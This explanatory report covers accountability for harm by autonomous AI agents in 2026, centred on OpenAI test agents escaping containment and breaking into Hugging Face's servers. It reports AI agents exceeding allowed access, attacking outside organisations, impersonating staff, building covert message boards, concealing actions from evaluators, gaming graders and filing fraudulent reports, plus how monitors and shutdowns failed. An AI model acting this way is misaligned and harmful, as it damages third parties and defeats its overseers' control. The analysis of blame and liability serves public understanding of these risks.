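# Accountability for harm caused by AI systems acting on their own: reporting, apology and liability

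## What counts as harm that no human chose

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to go there. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concluded that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This raises the question of who is accountable for damage that nobody ordered, and what that accountability involves.

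An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that an agent needs access to accounts, passwords and sometimes payment details to do anything useful. Whoever starts an agent has therefore already given it some of the means to do damage. For this reason, companies test new agents under containment, meaning technical limits intended to keep the agent inside a test environment or an assigned task. OpenAI's containment failed, and Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar failures involving their own models by late September.

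The affected organisations were third parties that had not built the agent, run it or agreed to deal with it. Agents also harm third parties outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 documented incidents involving agents already in use. The incidents in which the agent led the task include harm to people who had never used it, actions that nobody could undo, and lapses of supervision while the system still performed as expected.

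### Misuse, error and autonomous harm

Harm can come through an agent in three rather different ways, and much of the argument about blame depends on keeping them apart.

In a case of misuse, a person wants the harm and uses the agent to cause it. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Discovery of Autonomous AI Espionage Raises Legal and Regulatory Questions* (2025), AI carried out nearly the whole intrusion. The campaign was still misuse, because people chose its purpose.

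An agent can also make an error within its task, doing the kind of thing its operator (the person or organisation running it when it acts) asked for, but badly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a simpler system, a chatbot that New York City set up to advise small businesses, which wrongly told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled.

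Autonomous harm is harm caused by an AI agent's action that no person ordered, approved or intended. The agent still pursues its task, but by means that its instructions do not cover. OpenAI, for example, had asked its models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary hypothetical case, in which an agent told to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. In a similar real case, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Matplotlib code library, turned down a contribution from an agent, which then researched him and published a personal attack on its blog. According to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the person behind the agent later told him anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight. This is weak evidence,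 since someone who had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same.

Other writers classify these cases differently. Chocron and colleagues sort them by the operator's intent alone, which puts error and autonomous harm together as "unintentional harm". This suits their purpose of tracing an agent back to an account, because a criminal operator tries to wipe the trail that a careless one would leave. Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from "misalignment", in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Their test requires a view on what an AI system knows, and they concede that their own view is very expansive. There is sometimes evidence of what a system knew, as when one agent's written reasoning during the Hugging Face break-in described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope". But it is easier to test what people ordered and permitted,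 since instructions, permissions and logs are often enough to settle that without any theory of machine knowledge.

Some cases are borderline under any test. Suppose a stranger plants an instruction on a web page, and an agent that reads the page starts copying out somebody's data. Chocron and colleagues count this as unintentional because the operator meant no harm. But the stranger did choose the harm, so for assigning blame the case looks more like misuse by an outsider. Choice also comes in degrees. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on the law of civil wrongs, distinguishes plain tool use from "collaborative planning" and "autonomous drift". A user who worked out half of a plan with an agent has a weaker claim that they didn't choose the outcome than one who typed a single line and left the agent to work alone.

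Specialists also disagree about whether an event has to cause harm to count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists this among the unsettled questions, since only some definitions include potential harm that never occurred. A definition limited to actual harm is mostly enough for compensation, because there is little to compensate without damage. But a regulator that wants to prevent future escapes has good reason to hear about an agent that escaped without harming anyone.

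### What people did choose

Even when no one chooses the harmful act, people choose the AI system's goal, give it tools, set the safeguards and decide whether to continue once something looks odd. OpenAI's staff did all of these before the July break-in, and they restarted the tests after an earlier security incident. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on the company's own technical report, that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

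Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has turned this observation into a scheme, which The Brighter Side's *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* summarises. He finds five layers of human decision behind any act of an AI system:

- the objective that the developer sets for it
- the training that shapes its behaviour
- the deployment, including its permissions and safeguards
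- the instructions that a user gives it
- the care that people take afterwards, in watching for failures and responding to them

At each layer he would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility.

The second of those questions carries most of the weight. Every AI system has an objective that some person set, so the bare fact of a human choice somewhere upstream cannot tell the careless from the unlucky, and Hilbert accepts that a place in the chain does not by itself make anyone liable. What matters is whether the person could have seen this kind of harm coming and had a reasonable way to reduce the danger. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, put the same thought to Tucker in terms of a tiger. The owner who leaves the cage unlocked did not intend what the tiger did, but knew that it could do it,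 and so answers for the missing lock. (Nelson was not sure that he would go so far as to call AI models tigers without locks.)

Some philosophers and lawyers think that a machine can still cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed, which they call a responsibility gap. Others deny that autonomy creates such a gap. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford white paper that takes this view. The disagreement has financial consequences because insurers also tend to look for human fault. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, treats it as an open question whether traditional policies will pay where there is "no identifiable human error or misconduct".

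### The parties around an agent

One party seldom makes all the choices. At least six kinds of party can be involved in a single incident, and The Indian Express notes in a survey of the legal questions that several of them could be defendants in the same case and bring claims against one another.

| Party | What it controls | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, its built-in refusals, and who gets access to it | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google |
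| Operator | The agent's goal, tools and permissions, and the decision to stop it | OpenAI, in its own internal test |
| Outside evaluator | The set-up of a test that it carries out for a developer | Irregular; Meta blames a misconfiguration by the firm for giving a model internet access |
| Software supplier | The quality of a product that others rely on for containment, and the repair of its flaws | JFrog, whose package software OpenAI used in its test environment |
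| Owner of an intermediate system | The security of an account or machine that the agent passes through | A customer of the cloud platform Modal, whose application an OpenAI agent took over |
| Victim | Its own defences and records, and the decision whether to complain or sue | Hugging Face |

The roles can overlap. In an internal test the developer is usually also the operator, but an evaluator that runs the agent on its own machines may count as the operator during the test. The owner of an intermediate system is also a victim, though to the target the attack may appear to come from that owner. A victim can also become a defendant, since customers whose data leaked from a company might sue it for letting the agent in.

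No party sees the whole event. Chocron and colleagues write that the company hosting the model usually has logs of every request to it but cannot see what the agent does in the outside world, while the victim sees the damage but cannot tell whose account the agent was using. This problem can persist even when the developer runs the agent itself, as it did in July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own tests until 20 July.

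Contracts can shift the cost among these parties. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term applies only between the provider and its customer, so a third party who never signed it can still seek compensation from either of them.

### Blame, accountability and liability

Moral responsibility here means deserving blame for what one did or failed to do. Accountability means having to explain what happened, face other people's judgment of it and bear the consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to pay for harm or submit to another court remedy, such as an order to stop doing something.

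Blame, accountability and liability are separate, as the example of a dog owner shows. Suppose her dog gets out of the garden through a fence that a builder has just declared sound, and bites a passer-by. Few people would blame her. They would still expect her to come to the door, explain how the dog got out and mend the fence, and in the many American states with strict dog-bite laws she would also have to pay the medical bill. If her insurer pays and she never speaks to the victim, she has met her liability but has not accounted for the harm. If she instead leaves the gate open all day and the dog stays in the garden, she has been careless but owes no compensation, because nobody was hurt.

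In an interview with Harvard University (2026), Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, says that if a Pomeranian bites you, you can sue its owner, but if a wolf bites you, there is no one to sue because it has no owner. He and two colleagues draw on medieval English law, which classified animals by how dangerous they were and whether anyone controlled them. Harvard Magazine explains that these categories were practical ways to manage risk and assign responsibility, not moral judgments. An AI agent that has escaped its containment fits the scheme awkwardly, because it has an identifiable owner, like the Pomeranian, but while it is loose it may be no more under control than the wolf.

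### Four legal rules

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. According to The Indian Express, a company that an agent broke into would need to show that the AI company neglected precautions against harm it could have foreseen.

Under strict liability, a company pays for damage its agent caused even if it took reasonable care, so the dispute shifts from the company's conduct to whether the agent caused the damage. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that some people want this rule for agents that break out, while others prefer a negligence standard.

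Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston notes in the same article that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that when an agent does it "the law treats it very differently, at least for now".

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, has an intent requirement, meaning that a person breaks it only by acting knowingly or on purpose. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that an AI agent's purposes would be hard to attribute to the company behind it.

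Intent requirements matter most in criminal law, where the state prosecutes in order to punish. In a civil case, an injured party sues for money or a court order, and the burden of proof is lower. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times that a prosecutor would need to show at least recklessness, which falls between intent and carelessness. He described it as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. American criminal law more commonly uses a less demanding test, which is whether someone consciously ignored a serious and unjustified risk. Under either definition, an AI system's escape that its makers did not expect would leave, in Just Security's words, "real victims and real damage, but no obvious person to punish".

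### From notice to sanction

Accountability usually follows a rough order. First, the victim, and sometimes an authority, learns that something has happened and who was behind it. An investigation then establishes what the agent did and which human decisions made it possible. After that, the organisation explains itself in public and, if it accepts fault, apologises. Expectations about how it should do so are called crisis response norms. Compensation returns the victim, as far as money can, to its earlier position. A sanction, such as a fine or a criminal conviction, punishes the wrongdoer and warns others.

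The steps can overlap or happen in a different order. OpenAI, for example, published a preliminary explanation on 21 July, weeks before it finished its investigation. But the later steps depend on the earlier ones. A victim cannot seek compensation without knowing whose agent caused the harm, and a court cannot judge whether the care taken was reasonable without a record of what people knew and when.

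The process can also stop partway. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI, according to The Indian Express. When Tucker wrote in late September, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the break-ins.

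## The 2026 incidents and the human decisions behind them

Judging the people behind the Hugging Face break-in requires knowing what they knew and when. Most of the public evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The company investigated itself, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a separate review, but it was about the models' behaviour. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own account of its staff's decisions, though that account includes several facts that count against the company.

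### How OpenAI set up the test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must find a flaw in a piece of software and show that it can exploit it. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, and on an internal research model it never meant to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist with hard problems and to work with other agents, drove most of the break-in.

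For these runs, OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It had good reason to, since a filter that refuses the task would hide how capable the model is. But it also ran the agents without two other protections: the standing instructions that tell its commercial coding agent to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI tested both after the break-in. With the instructions and software from its products in place, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These preliminary results from the company's own experiments suggest that it could have left the filters off and kept the other protections, although instructions to be careful might also lower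 the scores that the test is meant to measure.

The choice of tasks mattered too. ExploitGym's creators say that some of the tasks may be impossible, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. When the agents began to exchange messages without permission, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks, or given the agents a way to report a task as unsolvable and stop. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the agents that worked longest were the most likely to join the exchange.

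OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded cheating, though nobody there decided to teach the models to cheat. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio explained the mechanism in a September essay: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI's figures fit this explanation, since attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. The human decision was to rely on automated graders that could not reliably detect how an agent had reached its answer.

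OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but applied it mainly to its staff's coding agents and much less to research tests. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

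### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal software service, asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, so the service became a message board, which OpenAI had never intended. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. Around that date an internal team that OpenAI does not name noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of unauthorized internet access.

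One team had therefore seen both of the behaviours that made the break-in possible more than six weeks before it happened, but the news does not seem to have spread far. OpenAI later said that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", in a statement SiliconANGLE quoted when reporting on agents that had edited a wiki. OpenAI had treated the wiki edits as a research matter too. In the same statement, carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before July, and had described them in its own publications. This habit of treating misalignment as research probably explains why what the team saw in May did not prompt a security response.

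The team could have asked for a pause in training or asked the security staff to close the route to the internet. Either step would have affected training as well as containment, because the agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model.

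On 13 and 26 May, agents used Hugging Face users' login tokens, which were publicly visible online. On 26 May they also created material on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the 26 May incident to the July break-in.

The next warning went straight to the security staff. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the internal software service, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the service as an improvised message board and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

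Their decision not to stop the run is partly understandable. A test of hacking ability will naturally set off security alarms, and the activity they could see was inside OpenAI's own network. They do not appear to have known about the administrator rights, which responders discovered only on 5 July. Yet stopping would have caused little disruption, because no customer depended on the run. OpenAI has since changed the rule, and the teams on call are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. If this rule had applied on 27 June, the run would probably have stopped.

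In another case, OpenAI halted internal use of a model while it built new safeguards. The blogger thezvi praises this decision in *openai shares some alignment problems*.

### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the software service made it crash. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone or something had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known route to administrator rights. OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, the software's supplier, on 6 July and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

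OpenAI offers two explanations for what went wrong. The first is that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. This may well be true, but the responders on 27 June had identified the board, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI as an organisation therefore had the information but failed to get it to the people who decided on the restart.

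The second explanation is that the agents got out again through a different, previously unknown flaw in JFrog's software. No repair made on 5 or 6 July could have covered it. But by then the security staff knew that agents in this test had found one unknown flaw in the service and used it to take control, so they had good reason to expect the agents to look for another.

OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until it understood why the agents had attacked the service, or cut off all their access to it, as it did on 20 July. It could also have restarted the tests with the less persistent of the two models. The technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

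Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, which is a fair defence of the on-call staff in June. It is a weaker defence of the restart, because by 5 July the responders were dealing with a full compromise, not just an ambiguous alert.

### What the agents reached

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Over the next few days they used several other parties' accounts and systems on their way to Hugging Face:

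- 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials, which an agent found in a public dataset on 10 July and shared with the others
- an application belonging to a customer of the cloud platform Modal, which agents took over on 9 July and used as a base
- a user's account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", where agents kept credentials and other material from 9 to 13 July

Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained intact. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that one account.

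The break-in at Hugging Face itself lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production servers behind the company's live service and took complete control of at least one. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories, saw limited internal data and collected credentials, including some for the company's internal messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's product.

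Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. The agents took little compared with what they could have reached, which limited the harm to customers. By OpenAI's account, nobody there had noticed the attack, so nobody there was restraining the agents.

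### Shutting the agents down

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. The hacking tests continued. OpenAI had found its own agents in control of an internal system less than two weeks earlier, and could have checked whether they had also broken into Hugging Face. The connection was harder to see because its leaders didn't know about the message board.

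An attack on its own systems finally alerted OpenAI. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research environment, where agents were gaining administrator control of a group of OpenAI's machines. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials were ones it had already replaced. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day and sharply reduced the research environment's internet access.

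Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was off, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had identified only after the first shutdown. OpenAI says it is now building company-wide tools to find and halt such runs. With these tools, the July shutdown might have taken hours.

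An episode on 20 September raises doubts about how far the new controls had progressed. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

### Other cases in 2026

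Anthropic and Meta both first blamed problems in the test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, and attributed this to failures in that environment (Simmons, 2026, *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*). In September it found a fourth case of unauthorised access to a third party's systems (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a security test. It blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

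A misconfiguration is a human mistake, so this explanation identifies something people could have done differently, but it is incomplete. An internet connection makes it possible for a model to attack a stranger. Whether it does also depends on how its developer trained it and what the test rewards.

Several of OpenAI's other cases predate July. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) describes an outside report that linked OpenAI's agents to a May campaign against RubyGems, a service that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language. California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

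In October OpenAI itself published four more cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. In one, an agent wanted hospital statistics from a government website, which initially refused its request. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether going on was ethical, but it found a way in and downloaded 24 years of data. OpenAI has not named the website, so it is unclear whether this case overlaps with the Australian one. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something, after reasoning that the wallet was public and that anyone could steal the funds. It called them "effectively abandoned" only later. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes a third, in which an agent looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system and changed it. The agent kept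 its access even after the changes were reversed, and did not tell its evaluators what it had done. The fourth agent knew it had no permission to use the web but connected anyway, and continued after it had finished its task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). The figure is second-hand, from a small trade site. If it is right, such behaviour is common enough that anyone running these tests on the live internet should plan for it.

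The clearest example of human decisions contributing to an incident is from October. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was testing how AI agents behave when a task has no solution. It told them to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop or give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and confidential records. Some posed as Epoch employees. The researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents returned to the real one. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that within three hours Epoch recorded 36,411 requests to a test page it had set up for the agents, and 487 messages on a channel that let them write to its staff. Trajectory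 Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

Nobody told these agents to hack Epoch, so the case counts as autonomous harm. But the company chose an impossible task, named a real organisation as the source of the answers and forbade the agents to quit. In July, OpenAI had unintentionally created a milder version of these conditions by giving persistent models tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

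By November, similar behaviour had appeared in released products. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Muse, Meta's agent, read an employee's private messages in the Signal app. The employee did not recall giving it access. Meta called such cases isolated and says users control what Muse can reach. The security company NewCore found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into NewCore employees' apps, without success. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. In that case the operator and the victim are the same, so there is no third party to compensate.

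Some failures that people blamed on agents do not belong with these cases. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router. After the outages, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence was responsible.

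| Case | Operator | Victim | Harm | Human decision or misconfiguration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI, according to an outside report | RubyGems and a related documentation site | Break-in to servers; more than 2,000 packages published | Unclear | The Hacker News |
| Australian government websites, June | OpenAI | Australian government | Access to non-public data (alleged) | Testing without adequate safeguards (alleged) | IBTimes UK |
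| Hospital statistics, June | OpenAI | Unnamed government website | Download of 24 years of data without permission | Live internet access during testing; a grader that did not consistently flag the behaviour | Forlini |
| Internal system, June | OpenAI | Unnamed organisation | Changes to the system; download of 147,451 rows of non-public data | Live internet access during testing | Financiarul |
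| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | OpenAI | Owner of the wallet | Unauthorised payment | Live internet access during testing | Forlini |
| Anthropic's first three cases, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations | Unauthorised access | Failures in the test environment, according to Anthropic | Simmons |
| Anthropic's fourth case, disclosed in September | Anthropic | A third party | Unauthorised access | Unclear | Muncaster |
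| Meta's model, disclosed in August | Unclear | An outside organisation | Break-in | Misconfiguration that gave the model internet access | Nairametrics |
| UK government tests | UK AI Security Institute | Parties on the live internet | Unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs | Tests with access to the live internet | Cross |
| External chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI | Provider of the chatbot | Unauthorised access (alleged) | No automatic stop after detection (alleged) | IBTimes UK |
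| Epoch AI, October | Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI | Attempts to reach confidential records; impersonation of staff | An impossible task, with orders never to stop | AndreyEx |
| Muse, November | A Meta employee | The employee and the people writing to them | Reading of private messages | Disputed: whether the user had granted access | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| Grok Bot, November | NewCore | NewCore | 31 failed attempts to get into apps | Owner had connected apps to the bot earlier | Daily Caller News Foundation |

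### What the figure of 80 counts

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to KPBS, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. That figure is OpenAI's own count of losses of control, not a count of confirmed attacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta blurred the difference when he called the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office has used the phrase "cyber incidents" for the whole set.

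A loss of control does not always harm anyone outside the company. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI lists this among its public incidents, though no outside victim is known. A single loss of control can also affect several parties, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

The public has details of only some of these events. OpenAI released six reports on 16 September, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and its list had grown to 19 by mid-October. California counts 27 that OpenAI had made public by the time of the lawsuit, which leaves more than 50 that OpenAI had described only to investigators. Without details of those, outsiders cannot tell how many resembled the break-in at Hugging Face and how many were harmless. OpenAI says that break-in is the most severe case it has found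 so far, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

Two other figures are for organisations rather than events. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have reached their systems. It added that a notice did not mean the models had seen private information or broken into anything, as El Balad's *وكلاء OpenAI يخرجون عن السيطرة* reported. The investigation firm Asymmetric Security separately concluded, from public records alone, that OpenAI's agents had accessed data belonging to 55 organisations between March and September, among them the US Department of Education. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, including visits to public pages. Asymmetric's researchers warned that some logs had been deleted or were inaccessible, so public evidence could not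 rule out access to sensitive data. California alleges that some of the intrusions exposed employees' personal data, according to Inc. Russia.

OpenAI has complained that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Its count is high partly because it has been searching some 50 petabytes of records for incidents, and a company that searched less would find fewer. These numbers are therefore not evidence that OpenAI's agents behave worse than its competitors'. For a fair comparison, the other developers would have to search as thoroughly and count the same thing.

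## Who is morally responsible when no one chose the act

Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, but several people made decisions without which the attack could not have happened. Whether any of them deserves blame is a moral question, separate from whether the company owes money or broke a law. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the early 2000s, when they used lifts and robot dogs as examples.

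### The argument for a gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that people who make and use learning machines were losing the control that blame requires. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together, their argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew enough to foresee it.
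2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters in use, so its makers and users cannot control or predict everything it does.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame them for the acts they could neither control nor predict.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
5. So for some harms there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias supports the second step with examples of ordinary machines. An office lift that learns from traffic patterns makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but could not have predicted this delay. In another example, a robot dog that can improve its own way of walking learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. The July break-in resembles the second example, since people set the goal and the machine found a harmful way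 to reach it.

Matthias was mainly thinking of machines that keep learning while they work. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed during a test, but its behaviour can still be hard to predict when it exchanges information with other agents. In July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, so what one agent discovered could change what the others did.

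Sparrow defends the fourth step. He imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks whom to try for the war crime. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would leave us owing it something if it turned out to be innocent. No existing machine comes close to meeting that condition. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this step, but the dispute matters little here, because a developer has good reason to shut down or retrain a dangerous model whether or not that counts as punishment.

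Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison also points to a weakness in his argument, because most people would blame the commander severely for sending children to fight, and his inability to control them would make it worse.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find some way to deal with the gap in responsibility, whereas Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons unless someone can fairly answer for what they do. Matthias's argument from necessity is weak in OpenAI's case, because the company never intended to release the model that drove most of the break-in, and the test could have waited.

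### Tracing blame to earlier choices

A drunk driver may have almost no control at the moment he hits someone. We blame him anyway, because he was in control when he decided to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. When an AI agent causes harm, tracing means looking for responsibility in the decisions to train the agent, give it tools, start it and leave it running, rather than in the harmful act.

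Both Matthias and Sparrow allow for tracing. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of its dangers, though he calls this "a different point". Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were negligent, and that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer knew of the risk.

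But he thinks that the artillery comparison breaks down as weapons become more autonomous. If an agent's actions really are its own, he writes, nobody else can be responsible for them. We don't treat people that way. A nightclub owner who hires a doorman with a record of violence shares the blame when the doorman beats up a customer, even though the doorman chose to do it. If hiring a fully autonomous person does not free the owner from blame, it is hard to see why using a less autonomous machine should.

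The argument for a gap also seems to require too much foresight. Someone who lights a bonfire beside a village on a dry, windy day cannot know which house will burn, but can foresee that one might. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but that does not matter much, because they needed only to foresee that the agents might attack systems outside the test. What courts count as foreseeable is a separate question.

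But tracing finds blame only where an earlier choice was at fault. The philosophers Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Society accepts this, and they think it can accept the same from AI if the risk of failure is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this assumes what is in dispute, since it is unclear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. This is a fair reply, but some choices would be hard to defend under any plausible standard. For example, OpenAI ran its hacking test without protections it already had in its own products, even though not all of them would have spoiled the test.

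### Many hands and four gaps

The July break-in traces back to several people, none of whom did very much. Different people each saw part of the problem in May, June and July, and each had some excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps in responsibility long before AI.

Kiener (2025) argues instead that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. This seems to be a better description of what happened in July, since nearly everyone involved could have done something differently. But their combined blame need not be proportionate to the damage. If ten people each overlook something small, each may deserve only a mild reproach, however bad the result.

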